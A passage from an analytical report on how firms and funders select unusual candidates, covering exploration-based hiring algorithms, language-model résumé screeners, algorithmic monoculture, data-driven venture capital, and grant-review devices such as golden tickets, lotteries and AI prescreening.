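Every model had a much higher yield than the recruiters. Based on the 2025 figures, making 100 hires would take about 1,000 interviews if recruiters chose the candidates, 370 with the exploring model and 310 with the updating model. Exploration would require about 60 more interviews per 100 hires than the updating model, although the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two models' yields over time.

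In the 2021 draft, updating the model improved the yield a good deal but hardly changed who got an interview. A feedback loop would be expected to have this effect, because the updating model gets new data only on the kinds of people it already selects. About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. Their share of those selected was well below that under the updating model and nearly twice that under the exploring model.

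The exploring model was not instructed to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, but because the company interviews about one applicant in 20, a small change in scores can move many people across the cut-off.

The main models used applicants' race and sex, which is legally doubtful in hiring. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black and Hispanic share of applicants selected by the exploring model fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Being Asian was very common in the data, and without that information, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more unusual to the model. Which applicants the model treats as unfamiliar therefore depends on what the company records about them.

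The researchers also tried an updating model with a quota that matched the applicant pool, but its yield was only about 10%. Applicants arrive continuously, so the quota required about one Black or Hispanic selection in each round of 100 applicants, however strong that round's candidates were. The exploring model could select several in one round and none in the next.

Exploration is meant mainly to help the company learn and so choose better later, but neither model visibly improved during the 16-month test. Li and colleagues cite the short period and the small number of outcomes as reasons, and they used simulations to see what learning might look like. In one, they made Black applicants steadily more successful during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired after an interview. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the updating model. When the researchers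 instead made minority applicants less successful, the exploring model sharply cut the number of them it selected. The long-term benefit therefore rests on theory and simulation, while the company's own data show mainly that exploration would have done little harm in the short run.

### Objections to the exploring model

The yield measures whether interviewers liked someone and whether that person accepted, not whether they became a good employee, so a model trained on it will learn the interviewers' prejudices too. It could also favour people with few other offers. Li and colleagues checked the second possibility by training models to predict offers, whether or not the applicant accepted. The results were similar. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 15% of those selected by the exploring model and less than 2% of those selected by the updating model. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article,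 *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*, Danielle Li treats acceptance as worth predicting, since a firm can waste many interviews on graduates of famous MBA programmes who have better offers.

The evidence on job performance is limited. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had a performance rating. In the analysis of 180 rated employees, those recruiters would have been most likely to select were less likely to get the top rating. The exploring model's scores had no clear relation to ratings, but employees it scored higher were more likely to be promoted. All of these employees had passed the recruiters' screening and the interviews, so the comparison leaves out the unusual applicants the company turned away. The comparison doesn't support the idea that recruiters were accepting a lower yield to get better workers, but it also can't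 show that the exploring model finds better ones.

The models' selections also never determined who was interviewed, so the models could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five, and its estimates for the rest stayed uncertain. This probably slowed its learning and kept its bonuses too high. If the five were unusually good in ways the records missed, its estimates for theatre graduates would also have become too high, though the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters makes that less likely. A live trial could settle these questions by assigning vacancies at random to the recruiters, the updating model and the exploring model, then following the hires for a few years.

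Exploration also has downsides for particular people. In the earlier example, the familiar applicant loses an interview despite having the better estimated chance. A team may have to interview someone who will probably fail, while what it learns mostly helps other teams later. Kuhnen and Oyer found in *Exploration for Human Capital* that uncertainty about whether MBA graduates would fit a firm's industry discouraged hiring, especially where firing and replacing people was expensive. Firms valued probationary arrangements that let them learn more before committing.

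Interviews are a fairly cheap place to explore for the same reason. The team can still reject the applicant, and a bad interview costs far less than a bad hire. The exploring model would also need fewer interviews than the company's existing practice. It would cost more only than the updating model, and a company could pay the difference centrally so that a team's results do not suffer. That would not help the familiar applicant who lost a place, but some applicants lose out in any change in selection, and the company's recruiters were already turning away many people the company would have hired.

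### Language models as screeners

Li and colleagues' models use a fixed list of recorded features, whereas a language model can read the whole résumé. It could take account of ten years spent running a family business even if the application form had no box for it. But its assessment may also depend on how the résumé is written. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that language-model screeners are sensitive to presentation even when an applicant's competence stays the same. This could hurt applicants from unusual backgrounds, who may not know how people in a profession normally describe their work.

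In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could choose the better of two applicants. They took 186 job advertisements and generated a résumé that met the requirements of each. They then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so that one applicant had all the other's qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 96% of pairs. Many other models did worse, and the models made more mistakes when the two résumés were similar. When the applicants were equally qualified, the models often chose one instead of calling a tie. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black applicants and women.

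The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher. But the test leaves out the hardest comparisons, such as between an applicant with a degree and one with experience that may or may not make up for not having one. These are more common than cases where an unusual applicant has everything a conventional one has plus something extra, which are rare. Castleman and colleagues' rule for deciding which applicant is better doesn't cover these harder comparisons, so even a perfect score would not show that a model treats unusual applicants well.

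Castleman and colleagues suspect that many employers use language models without adapting them. Like the fixed model, a language model used this way does not learn from the employer's own hires. The employer could add an exploration bonus, but would first need its own records of how many similar applicants it had interviewed and how they had done.

Some systems avoid penalising unusual careers by leaving information out. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) traces how one matching system uses a CV. The system ignores employment gaps and the names of employers and universities, and a varied career gives it more skills and job titles to match. The paper finds no way for the matching itself to penalise an atypical career, although a recruiter or client could still do so afterwards. This conclusion is based on the system's design, and comparing real applicants' results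 would provide stronger evidence.

### Many employers using one screener

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can normally try another, but this helps less if both use the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

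*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how often this happens. It uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from the vendor pymetrics, whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like people already in the job, which is an especially direct way of favouring applicants who resemble past hires. About 42% of applications scored below the cut-off of 0.5.

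The share of applicants who received no recommendations was 10% among those who applied for four positions and 4% among those who applied for ten. If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, these shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful benchmark based on each position's own rejection rate, and also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict.

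Part of the reason is that the vendor kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad result could affect a person's applications to other employers during that time. Also, 42 models served more than one company, and an applicant to two companies that shared a model received the same score from both.

When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for only a few jobs, usually of a similar kind. When the researchers simulated wider but still realistic searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

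Some of these people may have been weak applicants, whom separate and accurate screeners would also have rejected. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment looked independent across firms, but Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so few differences in quality could have led several firms to reject the same person. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the pattern at pymetrics came from shared mistakes. The pymetrics results also concern games, and a language model reading résumés could produce more or less agreement between employers.

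If the shared score is wrong about a kind of applicant, the mistake is harder to discover, because perhaps no employer has hired such people and seen how they perform. With separate screeners, another employer might hire them and find that they do well. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) considers how firms that see identical scores should choose whom to interview. One firm could gain by looking further down the list, where it would face less competition for good applicants. Li and colleagues expect a firm that explores alone to gain a similar advantage, but warn that the advantage may shrink if every firm explores, because the firms would then compete for the same overlooked people.

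A shared exploration bonus could also lead every employer to interview the same few unusual applicants and ignore the others. The vendor could avoid this by giving each employer a different random selection of applicants below the cut-off and, with the employers' permission, pooling the results. Each employer would need only a few exploratory interviews, and the vendor's models would learn from all of them.

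## Venture capital: data tools and the funding of unusual start-ups

A venture capital fund that misses the right start-up can lose more than all its other investments earn, while an employer that misses a good applicant loses one good employee. Venture capital firms raise money from institutions such as pension funds and buy stakes in young companies, usually over several rounds. The large profits come when a company first sells shares on a stock exchange (an initial public offering, or IPO) or when a bigger company buys it. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), which covers 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors, finds that rare extreme events drive portfolio results. Skill is therefore hard to tell from luck, and a start-up's chance of survival is a poor guide to its value.

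### Firms that adopted data tools

Dozens of venture capital firms have built platforms that automatically track start-ups and score their prospects based on patterns in the histories of earlier start-ups. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied how such firms' investments changed.

*Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024), a later study of the same industry, reports that Bonelli infers the adoption of data tools from job postings. This is a sensible proxy, since a firm that wants its own scoring platform needs people to build it. But a job posting doesn't show whether the partners follow the scores, so Bonelli's study measures the effects of a firm's turn to data, which may include the effects of other changes made at the same time.

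HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, an interview with Bonelli, explains how the study measures novelty. Bonelli compared the text of each start-up's business description with the descriptions of earlier venture-funded start-ups in the same industry. High "backward similarity" means other companies have already tried much the same business. The measure depends on wording, so it could classify an ordinary business as novel because its description is odd, or a new idea as old because its description uses fashionable phrases.

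After adopting data tools, venture capital firms shifted their investments towards start-ups that closely resembled earlier ones, a trait called high backward similarity. Within that group, they became better at picking companies that survived and raised more money. They also became less likely to back companies that reached an IPO or obtained highly cited patents.

Venture capital firms that adopt data tools might have been growing more cautious anyway. To separate the tools' effect from any such trend, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon Web Services, which let new companies rent computing power instead of buying servers. This made software and web businesses cheaper to start, so investors in those industries had more start-ups to screen. They therefore had a stronger reason than other investors to adopt data tools, and that reason was unrelated to their willingness to take risks.

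The argument works only if cloud computing changed these firms' investments mainly through the data tools, and it may also have had direct effects. It made start-ups cheaper to launch, which let investors place many small bets on untested companies. But that should have led them to fund more long shots, and Bonelli found the opposite. Cloud computing may also have filled the software and web industries with similar companies. This is a bigger problem for the argument, because it could make the companies in a portfolio more alike without any scoring. Bonelli words the claim carefully, describing the variation as "plausibly exogenous" and saying that it suggests a causal effect.

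### How better predictions can lower returns

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 80 start-ups, half of them familiar and half unusual. Of the familiar ones, 40% succeed and return $3 million each. Of the unusual ones, 15% return $3 million each and 5% return $50 million each. The rest return nothing. The fund then adopts a tool that raises the success rate of its familiar picks to 50% but doesn't change the returns on its unusual ones.

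| | Familiar | Unusual | Successes | Total returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 40 | 24 (30%) | $166m |
| Tool, same mix | 40 | 40 | 28 (35%) | $178m |
| Tool, more familiar start-ups | 60 | 20 | 34 (42.5%) | $149m |

If the fund keeps the same mix of unusual and familiar start-ups, the tool earns it an extra $12 million. Moving 20 investments from unusual to familiar start-ups then costs it $29 million, because an unusual start-up returns $2.95 million on average and a familiar one returns $1.5 million even with the tool's help. The fund ends up with more successes but $17 million less than it would have made without the tool, even though none of its predictions got worse.

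The result depends on how much each big winner returns. If each returned less than $21 million, the fund would be right to move its money. A fall in the number of IPOs therefore doesn't by itself prove that adopters earn less.

A fund would make this mistake if its records understated the returns on unusual start-ups, which can easily happen. If the records contain 20 start-ups of some unusual kind, and one in 20 of that kind is a big winner, there is a 36% chance that the records contain no big winner. Start-ups of that kind would then appear to return about $0.5 million for each million invested. If only one in 100 were a big winner, but each big winner returned $250 million, the true average would be the same and the chance of finding none among the 20 would rise to 82%. The fund would then need about 300 such start-ups on record to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one big winner.

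Sometimes the records include a big winner by luck, which makes that whole kind of start-up look much better than it is. Analysts often guard against such flukes by trimming extreme values or by predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a company raises another round. Either choice makes the forecasts steadier, but it also leaves out the rare, very large returns that are most of the reason for backing unusual start-ups. Trimming had a similar effect on the gain from new products in the car-parts trial, and venture returns are far more uneven than sales of car parts.

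Bonelli explains the findings by arguing that data tools give investors an advantage in forecasting outcomes that occur often in historical data. The tools are less helpful for forecasting rare successes, because the data contain few examples and the next success may not resemble them.

An exploration bonus like the one in the hiring study would help less here, because a few dozen failed investments provide very little evidence about a one-in-100 event. A fund that stopped exploring after those failures would have spent money on an experiment too small to give an answer.

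### Start-ups outside an investor's network

Even before they had scoring tools, venture capitalists found companies mainly through people they knew, and this also excluded unusual founders. About 60% of investments come from an investor's network, according to research that Crumling cites, and 79% of venture-funded American start-ups are in California, Massachusetts or New York. A tool that searches company registers, websites and hiring data can find companies that an investor's acquaintances would not have mentioned.

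Crumling tested this on 78,445 first-time investments by 1,985 American firms between 2000 and 2022. Crumling counted a firm as data-driven from the date it hired its first data specialist, excluding specialists hired to help the start-ups it had invested in. After that date, firms were 9–13% more likely to invest in the areas with the least history of venture capital. Firms that had specialised in one industry became about 40% more likely to invest in a different one.

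In a later summary for the ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Crumling says the firms made about 20% more out-of-network investments a year, but not more investments overall. The effect was stronger for first-time founders and for those who had not attended elite universities. Firms that are expanding might both hire data specialists and search more widely, so Crumling compared the firms that hired data specialists with firms that hired a new partner in the same year. The comparison firms grew as much but did not broaden their search to the same extent.

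Crumling also used firms' investments in AI companies before 2010 to predict which firms would later adopt data tools. This helps only if early AI investing affected firms' later choices through the tools alone. A firm that backed AI companies in 2005 may have been more adventurous than others, which could also have influenced its later choices.

### Do the two results conflict?

Crumling and Bonelli mean different things by "unusual." Suppose two founders in Tulsa sell booking software to dentists. An investor in San Francisco would probably never have met them, so they are outside the network in Crumling's data. But if the industry has already funded fifty companies that sell booking software, their company has high backward similarity in Bonelli's data. A data tool could easily find these founders and score them well, while giving a low score to a more unusual business near the investor's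 office.

In the account given to HEC Paris, Bonelli compares the start-ups that firms choose with earlier venture-funded start-ups across the industry, so a firm can enter a market that is new to it and still choose a well-tried type of company. Crumling describes the result slightly differently, as a shift towards start-ups similar to a firm's own previous investments, which would be harder to reconcile with firms branching out into new industries.

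The results on major successes are harder to reconcile. Among start-ups that survived the early rounds, Crumling found that data-driven firms' out-of-network investments were more likely to reach an IPO or a high-quality acquisition than either the same firms' in-network investments or other firms' out-of-network ones.

This comparison leaves out the companies that failed early. If six of every 100 start-ups in each group become major successes, but 60 in-network start-ups survive and only 40 out-of-network ones do, the success rate among survivors is 10% for in-network start-ups and 15% for out-of-network ones. Crumling found that out-of-network companies were no more likely than in-network ones to get early follow-on funding, and suggests that distance makes out-of-network companies harder to monitor. The advantage among survivors may therefore overstate the advantage at the time of investment.

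Out-of-network deals may also be too few to change a firm's overall record. If a firm makes 50 new investments a year and 10 are outside its network, a 20% increase brings that number to only 12. Those 12 could do very well while the other 38 produced fewer breakthroughs than before. Applying Bonelli's similarity measure to Crumling's out-of-network deals would show more directly whether the tools lead firms to new kinds of company or to familiar kinds outside their networks.

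An earlier study, *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), compared matched portfolios and found that a data-driven strategy tended to increase successful exits, both IPOs and acquisitions. Many acquisitions are modest, so exits could rise while very large successes became rarer. The study also found that data-driven investing reduced racial bias but increased gender bias and bias towards local companies. The finding on local bias conflicts with Crumling's, perhaps partly because the two studies identified data-driven firms differently.

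### Whether other investors fund what adopters miss

If a data-driven fund turns away an unusual start-up and another fund backs it, the first fund loses a possible winner but the economy does not. The company may even get an investor who understands it better. Bonelli argues that adopting data tools can affect innovation, but a change in the adopters' portfolios shows this only if the founders they reject cannot find similar funding elsewhere.

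Founders with low scores could probably turn to other investors while only a small minority used data tools. Bonelli counted dozens of adopters, and Crumling's American sample alone has nearly 2,000 firms. But Crumling also cites a 2023 forecast by the research company Gartner that 75% of venture capitalists would use data technologies in some way by 2025. A founder with a low score now has fewer investors to try who haven't seen a similar score.

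Investors without data tools are not reliably open to novelty either. Crumling describes earlier work by Lyonnet and Stern (2025), who used machine learning to show that venture capitalists back some companies that predictably do badly and pass on others that predictably do well, largely because of stereotypes about founders. So structural drag existed in venture capital before the tools did. But prejudices can vary between investors, whereas funds that train their models on the same past winners will tend to make the same mistakes, like employers that share a screener.

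Unlike most lenders, venture funds have a safeguard against entrenching past patterns. Funding rounds are often public, so a fund can learn from start-ups it rejected if another investor backed them. But the public record is skewed, because companies announce successes more readily than failures, and it contains nothing about the kinds of company that every fund rejects.

Crumling found that other investors follow data-driven firms into new places. After such a firm first invested in an area with little venture capital, the number of local start-ups getting their first venture funding rose by 22–29% over five years, compared with similar areas. The number of investors active there rose by about as much. However, only 26 areas received such an investment, and the firms may have chosen places that were about to grow anyway, since their tools track hiring and web traffic, which are early signs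 of growth.

These gains concern neglected places and provide little evidence about neglected ideas. Founders may also respond to the scores. Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, asks whether they will start to create businesses that resemble past ones because those get funded. If so, funds' lists of rejections would miss part of the loss, because some companies would never be founded.

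### What partners can overrule

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people at firms that make substantial use of AI, mostly in Europe and North America. Humans still make the final investment decisions at these firms, partly because the firms' institutional investors require human approval. Partners can therefore reject any high-scoring start-up.

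Rejections are harder to override, because most of the data-driven firms use scores with explicit thresholds to decide which companies a person will look at. One firm's system takes in about 1,000 leads a week and narrows them to a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5–7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. A partner can hardly make an exception for a company they never see, unless somebody mentions it. Personal networks, which the tools were supposed to make less important, may then become the main way around a low score.

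Hellmann and colleagues report that some firms loosen the filter to avoid losing atypical founders, and accept more false positives, meaning start-ups that pass the screen but turn out to be unsuitable. Others rely more on measured performance, especially in later rounds, when a company has more of a record. A looser filter, like an extra interview, is a form of exploration that takes fairly little effort. But it admits start-ups just below the old cut-off, and a very unusual company may score far below it.

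Language models may help investors assess unusual companies, because they can read a business plan that has no close precedent. The firms in the interviews mostly use them to turn pitch decks, call transcripts and financial models into comparable records. This saves time, but if the standard record has no field for the unusual part of a plan, that part may be lost before anyone scores the company.

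In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues used a language-model agent on a venture capital database to examine whether such models can improve the selection of start-ups. Historical tests of this kind need great care because a model's training text may include which start-ups from 2015 became famous, and a distinctive business description can identify a company even without its name. The problem is worst for rare major successes, since they get the most press coverage. A cleaner test would have the model score today's start-ups and compare the scores with the companies' later outcomes, although this could take ten years.

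A fund that wanted a proper way to make exceptions to its tool's scores could send partners a few randomly chosen start-ups each week that scored below the cutoff. It could also reserve a fixed share of its money for companies that a partner supports despite a low score. The partner would write down what the tool had missed and how large the company might become. The random selection would show partners companies that neither the tool nor their friends would have suggested, and the reserve would keep the fund from investing only in familiar kinds of business.

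The fund would have to wait a long time before it could judge these exceptions by their returns. Even then, luck could mislead it. If one unusual start-up in 20 is a big winner, a partner who picks ten at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one and will probably look skilled, while a partner with real insight could easily find none. The fund can check a partner's written reasons sooner, for example by seeing whether the customers the partner expected have appeared. Few funds will ever make the hundreds of unusual investments needed to learn much alone, so several funds could also pool their results.

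## Research grants: special routes for unusual proposals

Venture capital firms moved towards start-ups like earlier ones after adopting data tools, but research funders may have been marking down unusual work long before they had any software. A funder typically sends each proposal to several experts, averages their scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. Some funders suspect that this process rejects the most original proposals, so they have created special routes to fund a few of them.

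### Lower scores for the most novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this suspicion in a real competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on hormone-related disease and received 150 proposals. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's names, and the evaluators did not confer.

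To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with keywords from the standard medical vocabulary, about 12 on average. They then calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 33 new pairs would count as half new. Every new pair counts equally, whether the combination is inspired or silly.

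The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. That estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, but scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Innovation Growth Lab, summarising an earlier version of the study, reports a drop of 4.5 percentile points in expected rank for each standard deviation increase in novelty.

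The size of the penalty depends on statistical controls. Without them it was 0.25 points, indistinguishable from zero. The controls covered topic, length and the applicant's publication record, and the researchers had all of these only for applicants from the host university. That left 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues point out that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, so the novel proposals may have had other strengths that hid it. Even so, 50 proposals is a small sample for an estimate that depends so much on controls.

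Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. Evaluators protecting their own territory should have been hardest on novel work close to their own field, but they were not. If novelty only made quality harder to judge, scores should have been more spread out for novel proposals, which the researchers did not find. They think experts misjudge new combinations because they rely on mental models built on old ones. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that very novel proposals are worse on average, because nobody observed how the research turned out.

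If the misreading is real, adding reviewers won't correct it. Random error in a single score was about 1.7 points, and averaging 14 scores cuts that to about 0.45, but averaging does not reduce a penalty that all 14 reviewers apply.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines grant renewals at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Its results suggest that reviewers penalise scientists who change direction.

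### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. According to Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, each reviewer usually gets one ticket per call for proposals, to use on something exceptionally promising that the panel may overlook because it is risky, innovative or niche.

Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has run such a scheme since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme, which funds untested ideas that will probably fail but could matter a great deal if they work. Three reviewers independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each reviewer also has one "decisive vote" for a proposal they consider truly extraordinary, and must submit a written comment with it. The foundation "strives to grant" every proposal that receives a decisive vote, but its staff and advisers can still disqualify an applicant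 whose CV shows too little expertise, and the board makes the final decision.

Each reviewer has only one decisive vote, but together these votes could affect many awards. The panel has 21 members, according to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process*, and the 2025 round funded 52 of 319 applications, according to Aarhus University's *Villum Experiment grants to Zollmann and Gellersen*. With three ratings per proposal, each member would have read about 45 proposals. If all 21 members had used their decisive votes on different proposals, they could have settled up to 40% of the awards.

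The foundation also had to limit how much its reviewers read. In 2025 it received 1,207 expressions of interest and drew 350 by lot before any reviewer saw them. Unusual and ordinary ideas therefore had the same 29% chance of reaching the application stage.

Suppose a panel scores four proposals out of 10 and can fund two.

| Proposal | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 |
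| C | 6, 5, 5 | 5.3 |
| D | 9, 3, 3 | 5.0 |

By default, the panel funds A and B. If the reviewer who gave D a 9 uses a golden ticket, D gets a grant instead of B. If the funder adds a third grant, B keeps its grant and D takes the one that would have gone to C, which has the next-highest average score.

Whether the ticket is a good idea depends on how reliable the 9 is. If the three reviewers are equally reliable, the average is the best estimate and D is probably the weakest of the four. But if the enthusiast knows the field much better, the 9 deserves more weight. D overtakes B once the 9 has more than twice the weight of each other score, and at four times the weight, D's average is 7.0. In the medical-school experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to work closer to their own expertise, so a 9 from a specialist is probably a stronger signal than a 9 from an outsider. Rankings by the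 evaluator with the closest expertise also differed from those of the whole group by about 32 places out of 150.

Another weakness of the ticket is that at least one reviewer has to love the proposal. In the experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. A very original idea may get 5, 4 and 4 from three mildly doubtful reviewers, and none of them will use their only ticket on it.

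### A test on rejected papers

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested whether a lone enthusiastic reviewer tends to be right. Grant data are of little use for this because funders rarely publish individual scores for rejected proposals together with what became of the work. Wang used 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes each reviewer's score, and rejected papers often appear elsewhere and collect citations, so the problem of selective labels is much smaller than with grant data.

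Wang imagined that the conference could accept 10% more papers than it did each year, and compared ways of choosing them. One rule took the runners-up, the rejected papers with the best average scores. Another favored papers with a single strong supporter, ranking them by the gap between their two highest scores after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. In the example above, the raw gap is six points for D and one for C.

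The runners-up ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations over two years than a random draw of rejected papers. The papers with lone support ranked 1.1 points lower than the random draw, well within the margin of error. Wang also paired papers with the same average score, where one paper in each pair had at least one score above the estimated acceptance threshold. Across 698 pairs, the paper with a supporter did better by 0.17 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

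This result counts against the theory behind golden tickets, but the lone-support rule is a harsh version of a golden ticket because it deliberately ignores how much the other reviewers liked the paper. A real reviewer would probably use the ticket on a personal favourite. Ranking papers by their highest score is closer to what that reviewer would do, and it beat the random draw by 5.6 points, nearly as much as the runners-up did. The advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average score, so a reviewer's favourites seem to do well mainly because other reviewers like them too.

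Wang had data on scores but not on actual golden tickets, so the test also misses anything a reviewer knows but does not express in a number. Wang could not verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Average citations over hundreds of papers are also a poor measure of rare successes, which golden tickets are meant to find.

The US National Science Foundation has proposed its own trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request. Its panels may have many proposals to use them on. In Swiss data that Wang cites, 22% of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

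Villum Fonden's experience does not yet settle the matter. Aarhus University describes a study, paid for by the foundation, in which interviewees found mainstream funding conservative and controlling and the Villum grants more creative and flexible. The study concludes that the programme generally achieves its aim of promoting risky, novel research. But it covers the whole programme, which also uses anonymous review and favours risky proposals, so it can't isolate the effect of the decisive vote. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) uses data on 2,041 Villum applications, but to study gender.

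### Partial lotteries

From 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used a partial lottery in its "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas. A jury first checked the quality of proposals, and foundation staff then drew a share of the funded projects by lot. A proposal chosen in the draw doesn't need a reviewer to champion it, and nobody has to justify picking it over another eligible one.

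Suppose 40 proposals pass the quality check and the funder can afford 20. The jury picks the ten best, and a draw fills the other ten places from the remaining 30. A novel proposal that reviewers have marked down to 35th place would get no money under a ranking alone, but it has a one-in-three chance in the draw. If the quality check is too strict, however, the proposal never enters the draw. Proposal D, with its two scores of 3, might well fail the check.

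A lottery is easier to defend when the ranking is mostly noise. Wang describes an Australian study of 620 funded grants that found 59% would sometimes have lost with a different draw of reviewers, and only 9% of all applications would have won with every draw. Applicants can accept this argument too. People who applied to a New Zealand scheme that allocates grants by ballot favoured the practice by about two to one.

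*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects to the most common design, which gives every proposal above a threshold the same chance, because a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 5.5, B could win a grant while A got nothing, even though every reviewer preferred A. Letting the jury pick the best proposals before the draw avoids the most glaring cases.

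Two outside evaluators interviewed grantees of the German programme and examined awards made before and after the lottery began. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, they concluded that partial randomisation can make grantees more diverse and reduce the risk of bias. This conclusion is about who received grants, and more diverse grantees do not necessarily produce better research.

A lottery makes the second question much easier to answer than a golden ticket does. The winners are a random sample of the eligible proposals, so their results show how such proposals do in general, including those with mediocre scores. The proposals that lost the draw are a fair comparison group for measuring the effect of the grant itself. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation meant to find out what the lottery changed in an Austrian programme that has combined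 a jury with a draw since 2019.

### Programme managers who choose for themselves

At ARPA-E, an American government agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects and outside reviewers only advise them. Directors have no default decision to override in the usual sense, so they can fund a proposal they like without a special ticket or a quota of exceptions.

Wang summarises a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney of how the directors use this freedom. The directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The resulting portfolio showed no significant loss in short-term project performance.

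This result is more encouraging than the one for hiring managers who overruled a job test, where the people hired as exceptions left sooner. But finding no significant loss doesn't establish a gain, and short-term performance is a poor measure of research that might take 15 years to prove useful. The study also can't show whether the directors passed over better proposals, because the ones they rejected produced no results at the agency. The finding supports letting knowledgeable people take chances on divisive proposals more than it supports any particular rule for doing so.

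### Automated screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has added a software check before expert review. Its main biomedical programme gets 500 to 700 applications a year, uses about 200 reviewers and funds roughly one application in 20. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe using the software to look for weak applications so that reviewers have fewer to read. The researchers work for the foundation and its contractors.

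The system uses three language models, each trained on the full text of earlier proposals and their reviewers' scores. For the 2023 round, the foundation sorted past proposals into three classes by their scores on a scale of 1 to 8, with everything below 5.54 in the bottom class. The system flags a new proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experienced evaluators then look at each flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full review with the rest. The models receive no personal information about applicants, and the foundation checked earlier rounds for signs of bias by sex and region before it started.

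The models are trained on average scores, which hide disagreement between reviewers. A past proposal that scored 8, 4 and 4 would have averaged 5.33, so it would count as a bottom-class example, just like one that every reviewer disliked, and the models would learn nothing from the 8. If reviewers mark down novelty, a model that predicts their scores well will do the same. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that their system may flag proposals for being too innovative.

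In 2022 the foundation ran the system in the background while every proposal still went through the ordinary process. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals. The two evaluators would have kept 30 of these and removed the other 86. At the programme's usual success rate, about four of 86 proposals would win grants. Only one of these 86 did, so the system was picking out weak proposals, but it would have denied one researcher a grant.

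The evaluators also wanted to discard a second eventual winner, one of 13 unflagged proposals the foundation had slipped into the pile. Both winners differed greatly from what normally succeeds in the programme. A quick human check therefore had much the same blind spot as the software, at least when the evaluators expected most of the pile to be bad.

The system went live in 2023 and flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Evaluators rescued 35 of these and removed 63. Over the two rounds they rescued 65 proposals, but only one reached an interview and none won a grant. About 80 proposals reach interviews in a normal year, so about ten of 65 typical proposals would have done so. Most of the rescues were therefore unnecessary, but each required only one full review, and the foundation tells evaluators that wrongly removing a good proposal is the worse mistake.

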